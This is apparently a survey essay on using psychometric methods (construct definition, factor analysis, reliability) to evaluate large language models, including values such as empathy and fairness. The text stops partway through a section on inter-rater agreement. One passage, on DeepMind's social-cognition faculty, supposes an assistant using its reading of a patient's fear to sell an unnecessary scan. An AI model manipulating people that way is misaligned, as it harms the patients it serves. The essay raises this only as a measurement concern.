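# Using psychometrics to evaluate general-purpose AI for human values such as fairness and empathy

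## Why test theory has been proposed for evaluating AI

Psychometrics is the science of measuring traits that nobody can observe directly, such as reasoning ability, shyness or conscientiousness. It grew out of the first intelligence tests at the start of the twentieth century, and schools, employers and clinics now use its methods routinely. Researchers have recently proposed applying these methods to artificial intelligence, especially to large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text to produce text. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work, in which the model takes the test as a person would.

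Developers normally evaluate an LLM with benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of test questions or tasks with a rule for scoring them, and the result is usually a single number, the share of correct answers. This works well for a program with one job, such as playing chess, but users can ask a general-purpose system for anything. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone asking ChatGPT for a mathematical proof in the style of a Shakespeare play, a task for which no test had been prepared. Larger benchmarks don't solve this problem. BIG-Bench has more than 200 tasks, including some in biology and medicine, but it covers only a small fraction of what a medical assistant could be asked.

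A model's average score on a benchmark is a poor guide to how it will do on individual tasks, even those in the benchmark. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) points out that this figure is the same for the easiest problem and the hardest, so it doesn't help predict which ones the model will fail. The average is also a poor guide to scores on other tests. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an account of the same research, one model can score above 90% on a less demanding test of "reasoning" and below 15% on a harder one.

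An average score also doesn't show what kinds of mistakes a system makes. GPT-4 passed Japan's national medical licensing examinations, but LLMs taking them sometimes chose answers that a doctor must never act on. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Sun, Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to argue that a pass mark meant for people is a poor guide to whether a medical AI is safe.

### The basic concepts, through one example

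Sun and colleagues ask the reader to imagine a medical practice hiring a junior doctor. One candidate, Dr. Alex Ivy ("Dr. A.I."), has excellent exam results, but the practice would still want to know whether this candidate can talk to patients.

Communication skill is a *construct*, a property that nobody observes directly but that is supposed to account for many observable behaviors, such as describing a diagnosis in plain words or noticing that a patient is frightened. An *item* is one question or task in a test, which here might be a scripted consultation with an actor playing the patient. After many consultations, a statistical model can assign the candidate a number for communication skill, called the *latent trait*.

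*Reliability* is how consistent scores are when the trait has not changed. If two examiners watch the same consultation and give very different marks, the marks have low reliability. *Validity* is how well the evidence supports reading the score as a measure of communication skill rather than something else, such as medical knowledge or the length of the answer. A test can be reliable without being valid. For example, counting the words in each reply would give a perfectly repeatable score, but it would not measure communication skill.

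*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally distinguishes a system's *capabilities*, which are what it can do, from its *propensities*, which are what it tends to do. Values show up as propensities. For example, an assistant might explain a biopsy result clearly when its instructions ask for plain language but fall back into jargon when they don't, in which case it has the capability to explain clearly but lacks the propensity.

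Ye and colleagues trace the difference between psychometric tests and typical benchmarks to how their builders interpret a score. Benchmark builders tend to assume that a large enough set of questions covers an ability, so they treat the average score as the ability itself. Psychometricians assume that an underlying trait causes the answers, so they treat each answer as evidence about that trait.

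| | Task-oriented evaluation | Construct-oriented evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Rank systems on given tasks | Estimate the level of a named property |
| Role of an item | A sample of the task | Evidence about the property |
| Usual score | Average accuracy | Trait level from a statistical model |
| Route to a better test | More questions | Better questions |
| Test-takers needed | One is enough | Usually many |

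The last row shows a drawback of psychometrics. Anyone can run a benchmark on a single model, but the standard psychometric statistics are stable only with many test-takers.

### From psychometric AI to universal psychometrics

The idea is almost as old as AI research. Green proposed giving intelligence tests to machines in 1964, and around the same time Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric puzzles like those in such tests. Newell raised the idea again in 1973. In the 2000s, Bringsjord and colleagues named it "psychometric AI" and set the goal of building a system that would excel at every established and validated test of mental ability, including tests of literary creativity and mechanical skill.

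The obvious weakness of such a test is that a programmer can look at it first. Chollet (2019) observes in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that Evans had worked out the puzzles in abstract form and written the solution into the program, so its performance reflected Evans's intelligence. Test designers also make assumptions about human test-takers that don't hold for machines. For example, playing chess well is some evidence of a general ability to learn in a person, who had to learn the game, but not in a program built to play it.

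Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed "universal psychometrics", measurements that would apply to any intelligent system, including animals and machines. Chollet thought this more promising than reusing human tests. He recommended that AI researchers keep the psychometric aim of measuring broad abilities instead of single skills, the use of many tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen, and the formal standards of reliability, validity, standardisation and freedom from bias. He dropped the human catalogue of cognitive abilities as a template, since psychologists still argue about it and it may be too tied to people. He also excluded abilities that come from experience, such as reading and writing, because he wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills.

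*The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence* (McPherson, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term has many definitions, and McPherson uses it to mean a system that can perform tasks across a huge number of domains, including ones unknown when it was built. He compares pass-or-fail challenges, such as making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, with scored batteries of tasks, and judges the batteries better on all twelve of his criteria. The argument is short and relies more on what such batteries could be like than on any that existed.

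Unlike earlier programs, LLMs can attempt almost any test given in words. But their training data include so much published text that it is now hard to meet Chollet's condition that test tasks be unseen.

### The proposal of Wang and colleagues

Wang and colleagues, a group of AI researchers and psychometricians that includes Hernández-Orallo, combined these ideas for general-purpose AI. They propose moving from task-oriented to construct-oriented evaluation. They want to identify the constructs AI systems actually have, human-like or not, and warn against simply giving a model questionnaires written for humans. They expect three gains from this approach.

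Wang and colleagues' first and main argument is that measuring general abilities helps predict how a system will perform across many tasks. If the goal is a car that drives safely, they say, testing its driving is enough. But someone who wants to know whether a system can find its way through a new building, recognise a rotated shape and draft an engine blueprint would do better to measure spatial reasoning, which all three tasks need. They also argue that a system that does very well on communication, clinical reasoning and problem-solving should make a good medical assistant, even in kinds of practice that do not exist yet. They write that one could "confidently predict" this without testing the specific tasks, but that is too strong for their evidence. It comes from studies of people, in which cognitive ability and self-esteem predict school grades, and personality measures predict health,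 occupation and crime.

*Explanation* means being able to say why a system fails. If patients dislike the assistant, its developers could use a low score for communication and a high one for clinical reasoning to decide what to investigate first, which they couldn't do with only an overall score of 71%.

*Quality assurance* here means the routine checks of reliability and validity that psychometricians run on a test before they trust it. Many benchmarks have never gone through these checks, even though small changes in the wording of a prompt can change their results.

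The framework itself has three stages, and the medical assistant serves as the example in all of them.

To identify the construct a test should measure, researchers can work from the top down, starting with theory and expert opinion. One technique is the Delphi method, in which experts give their views anonymously so that the group does not sway them. Sun and colleagues describe a similar case, in which Google's researchers evaluated AMIE, a medical conversation system, using rubrics based on best practice in patient-centred interviewing and the criteria of a British clinical examination. Researchers can also work from the bottom up, collecting many scores and using factor analysis, which explains correlations among scores by a few underlying traits. Psychologists arrived at the Big Five personality traits this way. Wang and colleagues recommend combining the two approaches and expect early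 definitions to be partly wrong. For instance, psychologists first treated self-esteem as a single thing and only later separated a person's lasting self-regard from how they feel about themselves in a given situation. Some human constructs, such as emotional intelligence, will need new definitions for machines.

To measure a construct, test developers write a plan for the whole test (its length, its format, and how many items cover each aspect) and a specification for each item. Items should draw on the target construct and as little as possible on anything else, so a communication test should not depend on spatial reasoning. They can be abstract, like number series, to remove distracting context, or they can simulate real situations, which is more realistic but brings the context back. For scoring, Wang and colleagues favour item response theory, a family of models that give the probability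 of a correct response based on the test-taker's trait and the item's properties. This lets two systems answer different questions and still receive comparable scores, which developers of AI tests need because they have to keep replacing questions that may have leaked into training data.

To validate the test, researchers give it twice, check that its items give consistent results, and compare raters' scores. Then they check whether the test scores correlate with other measures as expected. Scores for critical thinking should correlate strongly with scores for argumentation and much less with scores for spatial reasoning. Scores for the assistant's communication skill should predict how satisfied its users are.

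Wang and colleagues offer only a plan. They built no test and scored no model, and they leave some basic questions open, including what counts as one test-taker when a single model can play any number of characters. Other researchers have since taken up parts of the plan. *Position* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues for adaptive tests, which estimate the properties of each item instead of averaging over a fixed set. The textbook *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2026) opens with validity and models a construct as a hidden variable that causes a system's responses.

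### Whether a few constructs can organise an AI system's behaviour

The proposal depends on the assumption that "a relatively small number of constructs" can explain the wide range of things an AI system does. Wang and colleagues take this assumption from behavioural science. In a footnote, they quote the psychologist Thurstone, who called it a faith and thought that denying it made science futile. As evidence that it applies to AI, they cite one study, by Burnell and colleagues, who analysed the performance of 29 LLMs on 27 tasks and found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Sun and colleagues report that these factors accounted for 82% of the variance in performance.

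In the extreme case where the assumption is false, every benchmark measures a separate ability and none of these abilities correlate. *AI Cartography* (2026) writes out this case as a statistical model. If that model fitted the data, constructs would add nothing, and testing task by task would be the only option. At the other extreme is a model in which a single general factor underlies every score.

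In practice, LLMs that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a factor analysis of 156 LLMs on ten benchmarks in which one factor accounted for 75% of the variance. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) puts the share at almost 70% in another dataset. The number of factors is less certain. The second analysis allowed for up to three, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) chose five. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found positive correlations between all pairs of six benchmarks, but the correlation between writing code and hard general knowledge was only 0.04, and any single correlation in the table could be based on as few as five models.

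A more basic reason for caution is that these analyses describe how models differ from one another. If developers with more computing power and better data produce models that are better at nearly everything, a strong general factor will appear whether or not anything inside a single model corresponds to it.

Predicting performance is a harder test of whether a few constructs organise it. If they do, a system's levels on them should help to forecast its success on questions it has never seen. Zhou and colleagues tried this with 18 scales. Some cover abilities, such as logical reasoning or modelling other minds, others cover fields of knowledge, and two cover other sources of difficulty. An LLM rated 16,108 benchmark questions on each scale, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. The researchers then ran 15 LLMs on the questions and trained a predictor of success for each LLM.

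The predictors were judged by AUROC, the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one the model got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. A benchmark average also scores 0.5, because it treats all questions alike. The predictors averaged 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks held out of their training and 0.75 on benchmarks held out entirely. Six well-chosen scales did almost as well as the full set.

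This is the best direct support for the assumption, but it has limits. Some of the predictive power comes from scales that describe the question rather than an ability: how unusual it is, how much material it contains and how easy it is to guess. Predictive accuracy fell most on unfamiliar benchmarks, where the proposal is supposed to be most useful, and the reasoning models accounted for most of that fall. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to thin coverage and a shortage of very difficult questions. The strongest model they tested was OpenAI's o1, which has long since been overtaken, so the shortage must be worse now. The check was also not independent, because several of Wang's co-authors took part.

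The assumption is also meant to hold for tendencies, not just abilities. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked for traits in the records of AI agents, which are LLMs that carry out tasks step by step with tools. They collected 345,667 records, analysed a sample of 27,803 covering 80 models, and computed 318 features, such as how often an agent plans and how often it uses words of certainty. They treated a feature as trait-like only if it was stable across different runs of the same task, it differed between models, and those differences carried over from one task to another.

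Only 79 features passed, a quarter of those measured, even though the thresholds were lenient, at a correlation of 0.3 between tasks and a tenth of the remaining variance lying between models. The 79 fell into six factors, with names such as "planful" and "talkative". Agents' behavior therefore has some trait-like order, but most of the measured features showed too little of it. Many of the features were very narrow, though, such as the odds that one kind of action follows another, and few psychologists would expect to find a trait there.

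The same filters can also produce evidence against a construct like communication skill. Suppose an assistant's marks for explaining a diagnosis were unrelated to its marks for calming a worried parent, or its rank among rival systems changed completely from cardiology to paediatrics. "Communication skill" would then be just a name for a set of separate tasks, and a score for it would not predict how well the assistant would do in another ward.

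### Why values are harder to measure than abilities

Wang and colleagues want to use the method to measure values as well as abilities, and they mention security and conformity, two of the basic human values in Schwartz's theory. But most of the evidence so far comes from questions with right answers.

Questions about values usually have no answer key, so raters have to judge the responses. For example, Sun and colleagues suggest testing a chatbot's empathy by having it talk to an actor who has just received tragic news. A joke would be wrong there, though it might be a kind response to a friend in a bad mood. A test without standard answers is harder to leak into training data, but its results depend on the raters, so Sun and colleagues want researchers to report how well the raters agree.

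Raters may not be able to agree on how an AI should express values such as empathy. One patient wants the prognosis straight away and in numbers, another wants to come to it slowly with family in the room, and two experienced doctors may differ over which is the better default. Averaging over more raters will correct for a mistake in a sum, but when raters disagree about candour, the average can be a position that nobody holds. This problem is easy to overlook in the literature. For example, Ye and colleagues list the finding that larger models generally align more closely with "desirable human values", which depends on someone's choice of which values are desirable.

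Having more of a value is also not always better. The chance of success rises with ability, but *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) shows why the same isn't true of propensities, such as risk aversion. For example, a system might choose between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average, these are worth $10, $15 and $5. A reckless system goes for the $500 and an overcautious one takes the $10. Only a system with moderate risk aversion picks the best option, the 50% chance of $30.

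They therefore give each item an "ideal band" with a lower and an upper edge. The chance of success is the product of two S-shaped curves, one rising at the lower edge and one falling at the upper edge, rescaled so that it is 1 in the middle of the band and about one half at either edge. Without the upper edge, this becomes the ordinary curve for abilities. They tested this method on risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red or blue, and "ultracrepidarianism", the habit of giving opinions on things one does not know about. In six families of LLMs, which they had pushed towards one extreme or the other, the propensity estimated from one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks. Propensities and capabilities together predicted behaviour better than either alone.

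Their framework also separates two kinds of test item. A system assigning staff to jobs succeeds only if it favours neither men nor women, so the band of acceptable leanings is narrow. Such a leaning makes no difference when the system adds up a column of figures, so a test full of items like this would make a biased system look fair.

Using an ideal band requires a way to decide where its edges belong. In the gamble, they can be calculated. For the other items, GPT-4.1 set them using rubrics that the researchers had written, and the researchers had designed the tasks so that one option was plainly better. With the medical assistant, someone would have to decide how much reassurance a frightened patient should get before it becomes false comfort, and the score would depend on that decision.

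## Choosing what to measure: theories of intelligence and patterns in the data

Wang and colleagues describe two ways to identify a construct, and both can miss things. The top-down approach starts from a theory, which may leave out a property that matters in a machine. The bottom-up approach starts from test scores, so analysts can find only what somebody has already tested.

### Starting from a theory of human intelligence

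Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, took the top-down route. They define AGI as an AI that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the range and the depth of its cognitive skills. Their template is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which arranges human abilities in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and narrow abilities such as finding a path through a maze by eye at the bottom.

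Psychologists built CHC theory by combining more than a century of statistical analyses of human test scores, and almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to one person at a time now draw on it. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore start from a theory that was itself built bottom-up from human data. Chollet had rejected this kind of catalogue of human abilities as a template for machines.

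They adapt the theory into ten domains worth ten points each, and the total is an "AGI Score" out of 100.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle that falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a geometry problem | 4 | 10 |
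| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
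| Speed | Copy out as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each domain's ten points are split among narrower abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, four points go to induction, two to deduction, two to theory of mind (working out what other people believe or want), one to planning and one to picking up unstated rules. In one theory-of-mind item, Mary takes a can of crisps to the supermarket till. The crisps are mouldy, but she hasn't seen inside the can. The system has to say whether she is likely to know about the mould.

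Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks, with examples, instead of one fixed set of questions. Graders can therefore use the best tests available at the time, and a developer can't raise the score just by training on a published dataset. Hendrycks and colleagues accept the drawback that two careful graders may reach different totals.

The scores are now out of date, as Hendrycks and colleagues still list only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their project page. The research group Epoch AI keeps a different single-number index of capability, on which GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 scored about 162.5 in June 2026. Points on that index can't be converted into AGI Scores, so they don't show whether newer models would still get zero for long-term memory storage.

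A total score can hide a zero on one ability, even when that zero is the most informative result. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a system that scores 90% overall but zero on memory storage. It would have a kind of amnesia, and people would have to explain their work to it again in every session. They recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total.

### DeepMind's ten faculties

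*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, also starts from research on people, but it draws on neuroscience and laboratory experiments as well as test scores. It lists ten "faculties". Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning and suppressing habitual responses). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

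Their protocol has three stages:

1. Evaluators give the system a broad set of tasks, each aimed at a particular ability. They keep the tasks private, vary the format and difficulty, and have an independent party check both the tasks and the results.
2. A large sample of people does the same tasks, with the same instructions and the same tools. The sample should represent adults who have at least finished upper secondary school.
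3. For each faculty, evaluators work out the percentage of people whom the system outperforms. The ten percentages make up its "cognitive profile".

If a system beats 95% of people at reasoning but only 20% at attention, its profile will show a serious weakness that an average would hide. The DeepMind team expects that a system above the human median on all ten faculties would do well in many real settings, but says that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to performance in practice.

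The human sample is the main improvement on the AGI Score, which uses an imagined adult as its standard, though a percentile among people may not mean the same thing for a machine. So far this is only a protocol, and the profiles in the paper are of hypothetical systems. The team also finds large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

The two schemes can also lead to different judgments of the same product, such as an assistant that saves notes on each conversation and rereads them the next day. Hendrycks and colleagues are suspicious of such workarounds. They call the use of very long prompts in place of stored memories a "capability contortion", because it makes up for a missing ability and hides the gap. The DeepMind team looks at how well the system keeps track of information over time, regardless of the mechanism. They would also test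 the product as a whole, including its built-in tools, although they admit that a search engine turns a test of historical memory into a test of searching. "Memory" is therefore a different construct in each scheme, even though both teams took it from psychology.

### Where values fit in the two schemes

Neither scheme has a domain for values. Hendrycks and colleagues spread social intelligence over several domains. They put theory of mind under reasoning and recognising emotion in faces under vision. Cognitive empathy, which is understanding what another person feels, comes under common sense, a two-point part of general knowledge. GPT-5 got full marks for both common sense and theory of mind. Their list of abilities does not include a tendency to treat people fairly or to care about their feelings.

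DeepMind treats social cognition as a separate faculty that covers reading social cues, theory of mind and social skills. The skills include cooperation and negotiation, but also persuasion and deception, which the team says could be harmful in some contexts. A system could therefore score highly on social cognition partly because it is good at misleading people. For example, an assistant could use the same ability to notice a patient's fear either to comfort the patient or to sell them an unnecessary scan.

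Burnell and colleagues treat a system's alignment with human values, its willingness to take risks and its manner with people as propensities. They consider propensities critical for decisions about deployment but leave a full account of them outside the paper's scope. The division is sensible because a score for what a system can do would be hard to interpret if it also depended on what the system tends to do. But it also means that even a perfect profile on all ten faculties would not show whether a system is fair or kind.

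Measuring a capability can also require a judgement about values. DeepMind's definition of social cognition, for example, includes responding "appropriately" in social situations and acting according to social norms. Someone has to decide whose norms count before anyone can score this.

### Starting from the scores

The main bottom-up method is factor analysis. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, give its basic equation:

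Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here Xᵢ is a test-taker's score on test i, and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the test-taker's level on the latent trait. The intercept αᵢ is the expected score when the trait level is zero. The loading λᵢ is how much the expected score rises when the trait rises by one unit. The term εᵢ covers everything else that affects the score, such as luck or a skill that only this test requires.

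A small invented example shows how analysts use it. Suppose many medical assistants take four tests. Two of them, explaining a diagnosis and calming a worried parent, are meant to measure communication. The other two, diagnosing from symptoms and choosing a treatment, are meant to measure clinical reasoning. All scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the intercepts are zero. The loadings are 0.8 and 0.6 for the communication tests and 0.9 and 0.7 for the reasoning tests, and the two traits correlate at 0.5.

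If the error terms are unrelated, the correlation between two tests of the same trait is the product of their loadings, so explaining and calming correlate at 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. For tests of different traits, that product is also multiplied by the correlation between the traits, so explaining and diagnosing correlate at 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.36.

| | Explaining | Calming | Diagnosing | Choosing treatment |
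|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining | 1 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Calming | 0.48 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Diagnosing | 0.36 | 0.27 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Choosing treatment | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 1 |

Real analysts see only a table like this and have to work backwards to the traits. They might first check whether one trait is enough. If it were, the correlation between any two tests would be the product of those tests' loadings on that trait. Splitting the four tests into two pairs and multiplying the pairs' correlations would then give the product of all four loadings, however the tests were paired. Here, the correlation between explaining and calming (0.48) times the correlation between diagnosing and treatment (0.63) is about 0.30, while the correlation between explaining and diagnosing (0.36) times the correlation between calming and treatment (0.21) is about 0.08. Because these products differ, a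 single trait can't have produced the table, though two traits could have.

Squaring a test's loading on a trait gives the share of the test's variance that the trait explains. The shares are 64% for explaining, 36% for calming, 81% for diagnosing and 49% for choosing treatment, and they average 57.5%. The percentage reported when a few factors are said to "explain" variance in AI performance is an average of this kind.

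The table doesn't show why communication and reasoning correlate. Perhaps a general ability contributes to both, or assistants need to reason to communicate well, or richer developers spend more on both. All three explanations fit the same numbers. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, recount how critics of human intelligence testing made this point about *g*, the general factor, and they apply it to the search for a *g* in machines. Researchers can avoid choosing among the explanations by treating a factor as shorthand for a set of correlations and saying nothing about causes. That is enough for replacing forty tests with four, but not for Wang and colleagues, who want constructs to explain why a system fails.

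### What factor analysis has found in language models

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) is the three-factor study that Wang and colleagues cite. It was the first to fit such a model to LLMs, three years before Burnell led the DeepMind paper. The tasks came from HELM, a large public benchmark, and the newest of the 29 models was from early 2023. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. The researchers chose the number of factors using a rule that balances fit against simplicity, and named each factor by looking at the tasks with high loadings. Arithmetic word problems loaded at 0.96 on "reasoning", questions about Wikipedia passages at 0.76 on "comprehension", and predicting the next words of varied English text at 0.88 on "language modelling".

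The best evidence that these are separate abilities comes from instruction tuning, which is extra training to follow requests. Tuned models tended to score higher on reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on language modelling (−0.50), which would be hard to explain if there were only one ability.

The analysis was fragile, though. Its factor model scored 0.70 on the comparative fit index, and psychologists usually want at least 0.90. Burnell and colleagues expected a poor fit with so few language models, and a second analysis with a method better suited to small samples sorted the tasks into nearly the same groups. But it used the same 29 language models. Two large InstructGPT models scored 3.58 and 3.11 on the reasoning factor, and the next best scored 1.04. Those two account for more than three-quarters of the variance in the published reasoning scores, so the factor largely describes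 how they differed from the other 27.

BBQ, a test of whether a model relies on social stereotypes, loaded at 1.01 on the reasoning factor, as high as the arithmetic problems. Using BBQ to rank these models on fairness would therefore have produced much the same ranking as a mathematics test. Burnell and colleagues suggest that BBQ loads on reasoning because a model has to work out the answer on the spot to avoid a biased response.

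Later analyses covered far more models but did not settle the number of factors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* covers 4,395 models on 19 tasks. With ordinary scores, one factor dominated, accounting for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. Models with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) tended to score higher on this factor, and the thesis concludes that the factor is mostly a proxy for size. It proposes a statistical model that includes size explicitly. In that model, three substantial factors replace the dominant one and account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance.

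The thesis's own results only partly support this conclusion. Adjusting for size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, so most of it remained. The three factors also appeared without that adjustment (41%, 37% and 14%), once the scores had been rescaled to allow for guessing and for the ceiling at 100%. The split therefore seems to come mostly from the rescaling. If a change of scale can turn one large factor into three, the number of factors in LLMs is not yet established.

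These studies are *exploratory*, meaning that the data determine all the loadings. In a *confirmatory* analysis, researchers fix some loadings at zero in advance and check whether the model still fits the data. In the medical example, they would assume that explaining a diagnosis has no loading on clinical reasoning. Researchers can combine the two routes this way, using a theory such as CHC to predict which tests should go together and then checking the prediction against the data.

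In 2024, Ilić and Gignac tried to fit a model based on CHC abilities, such as fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, and reading and writing, to test results from 591 LLMs. According to the thesis, they could not get an acceptable fit. They settled on a model with a general factor for every test and a second factor that mixed reading and writing with specialist knowledge. This is evidence against applying human categories directly to LLMs, although the benchmarks were not designed to separate CHC abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues had only two models, too few for such a check. Their ten domains are a reasonable list of things to test, but nobody has shown that they are ten distinct abilities in a machine.

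### Whether any definition of general intelligence is neutral

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues raise a more basic objection to the top-down route. They argue that intelligence is a "thick" concept, like health or well-being, which both describes something and judges it. Calling behaviour intelligent partly means calling it good in some way, so anyone who defines general intelligence has to decide which abilities are worth having. On this view, disagreements about AGI are partly about values, so more data will not end them.

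Definitions of AGI reflect choices about what counts as intelligence. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as systems that outperform people at most "economically valuable work", which leaves out much of the unpaid work people do for one another. Some definitions require physical skills and others exclude them. Most treat intelligence as a property of an individual rather than a group. Many also treat it as skill at reaching goals, whatever the goals are. A definition could instead include the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing, and a machine built to meet it might question its instructions.

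*Unsocial Intelligence* came out before both frameworks described above, but its argument applies to them. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills, use examples in English, and give hearing as many points as reasoning. They also add the ten scores, so a strength can make up for a weakness. If they multiplied the scores instead, GPT-5's total would be zero, because it got zero for memory storage. Both methods are defensible, and the choice depends on how much a single severe deficit should matter.

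A measure of intelligence that isn't based on a theory can still weight some abilities more than others. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU, a popular benchmark of exam questions, has 1,763 questions in its law category and 303 in chemistry. A simple average across questions therefore gives law almost six times the weight of chemistry, though nobody argued that law is a better sign of intelligence. Factor analysis has the same weakness, because its results depend on which tests researchers include.

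The usual reply is that a practical taxonomy doesn't have to be neutral or final, as long as its choices are explicit and open to revision. Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind call their list a starting point rather than a definitive account of cognition, and they expect AI systems to develop abilities that don't fit it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe their equal weights as one of many possible schemes.

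Blili-Hamelin and colleagues considered an earlier version of this reply, from researchers who wanted only a common language for comparing systems. They answered that the best language for tracking progress may not be the best one for assessing risk, so somebody still has to choose. They added that standards are hard to change once organisations build their work around them, as happened with university rankings. For example, a developer that has spent a year raising its AGI Score has a reason to oppose changes to how the score is weighted.

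The two sides are closer than they first appear. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept value judgements in a definition, but they want researchers to state them openly and to give the people whom AI affects a say in them. An expert team that promises to revise its own list meets only the first demand. Their argument also doesn't invalidate individual results. For example, GPT-5 could not recall the previous day's conversation, regardless of how much weight memory deserves.

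## Reliability: whether a repeated test gives the same result

Whichever way researchers choose a construct, a score for it is of little use if it would come out very differently tomorrow. The oldest psychometric account of this problem is classical test theory, which fits in one line:

X = T + E

X is the score a test-taker gets, T is the true score and E is error. Truong and Koyejo define the true score as the expected value of the score over hypothetical repetitions. It is the average someone would get by taking the test endlessly without learning from it or tiring. The errors average zero and are unrelated to the true scores, so the variance of X across test-takers is the variance of T plus the variance of E. Reliability is the share that comes from true scores:

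reliability = Var(T) / Var(X) = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E))

Suppose the communication marks of many medical assistants have a variance of 100, of which 80 comes from true scores. The reliability is then 80/100, or 0.8. The typical error in one mark is the square root of the remaining 20, about 4.5 points, so a gap of three points between two assistants could easily be due to error.

Reliability also depends on who takes the test. If test-takers have nearly the same true score, Var(T) shrinks and reliability falls, even though each score is as precise as before. Two Qwen models scored 94.8% and 94.9% on the materials science benchmark MaScQA, so it can't rank them. The same two models are 18.7 points apart on the harder problems of *FrontierMat* (2026).

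### Four ways to estimate reliability

Nobody can observe true scores, so psychometricians estimate reliability by measuring more than once. Wang and colleagues list four ways to do this that could also be used with AI.

| Type | With people | With an AI model | Common statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-retest | The same test on two days | The same prompts sent again | Correlation between occasions |
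| Parallel forms | Two equivalent versions | Paraphrased prompts | Correlation between versions |
| Internal consistency | Items compared with one another | The same, across many models | Cronbach's alpha |
| Inter-rater | Two examiners | Two LLM judges, or a judge and a person | Cohen's kappa, Krippendorff's alpha |

*Test-retest.* An LLM normally picks each next piece of text partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero it should always take the most probable option, but Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) note in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* that identical prompts can still get different outputs. Repeating a test can also reveal differences between models that a single run doesn't show. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), GPT-6-Astra solved all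 25 problems of one set in every run, while GPT-6-Sol solved only 16 of them in all three runs, although the two models' first-run scores had overlapping error ranges.

Parallel-forms reliability, or whether differently worded versions of a test give the same result, varies with the test. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers gave an 18-item questionnaire ten times to each of eight models, then gave it again with every item paraphrased. The average scores on the two versions correlated at 0.99. *AlienBench* (2026) uses a more open-ended task, describing an alien creature, and its ranking of models stayed only partly the same across five rewordings of the prompt.

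*Internal consistency.* For a test of k items, Cronbach's alpha is

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

If the items are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is zero. If test-takers who do well on one item tend to do well on the others, the total varies much more. For example, five items with a variance of 1 each, correlating at 0.5, give a total with a variance of 15, so alpha is 1.25 × (1 − 5/15), or 0.83. *FrontierMat* made a related check by correlating each problem with the rest of the test. Of these correlations, 73% were positive, with a median of 0.36, but only six models were tested, so the figure for any one problem is very uncertain.

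*Inter-rater reliability.* Raw agreement between judges is misleading when one label is common. Suppose two judges each call 90% of an assistant's explanations clear. By luck alone they would agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

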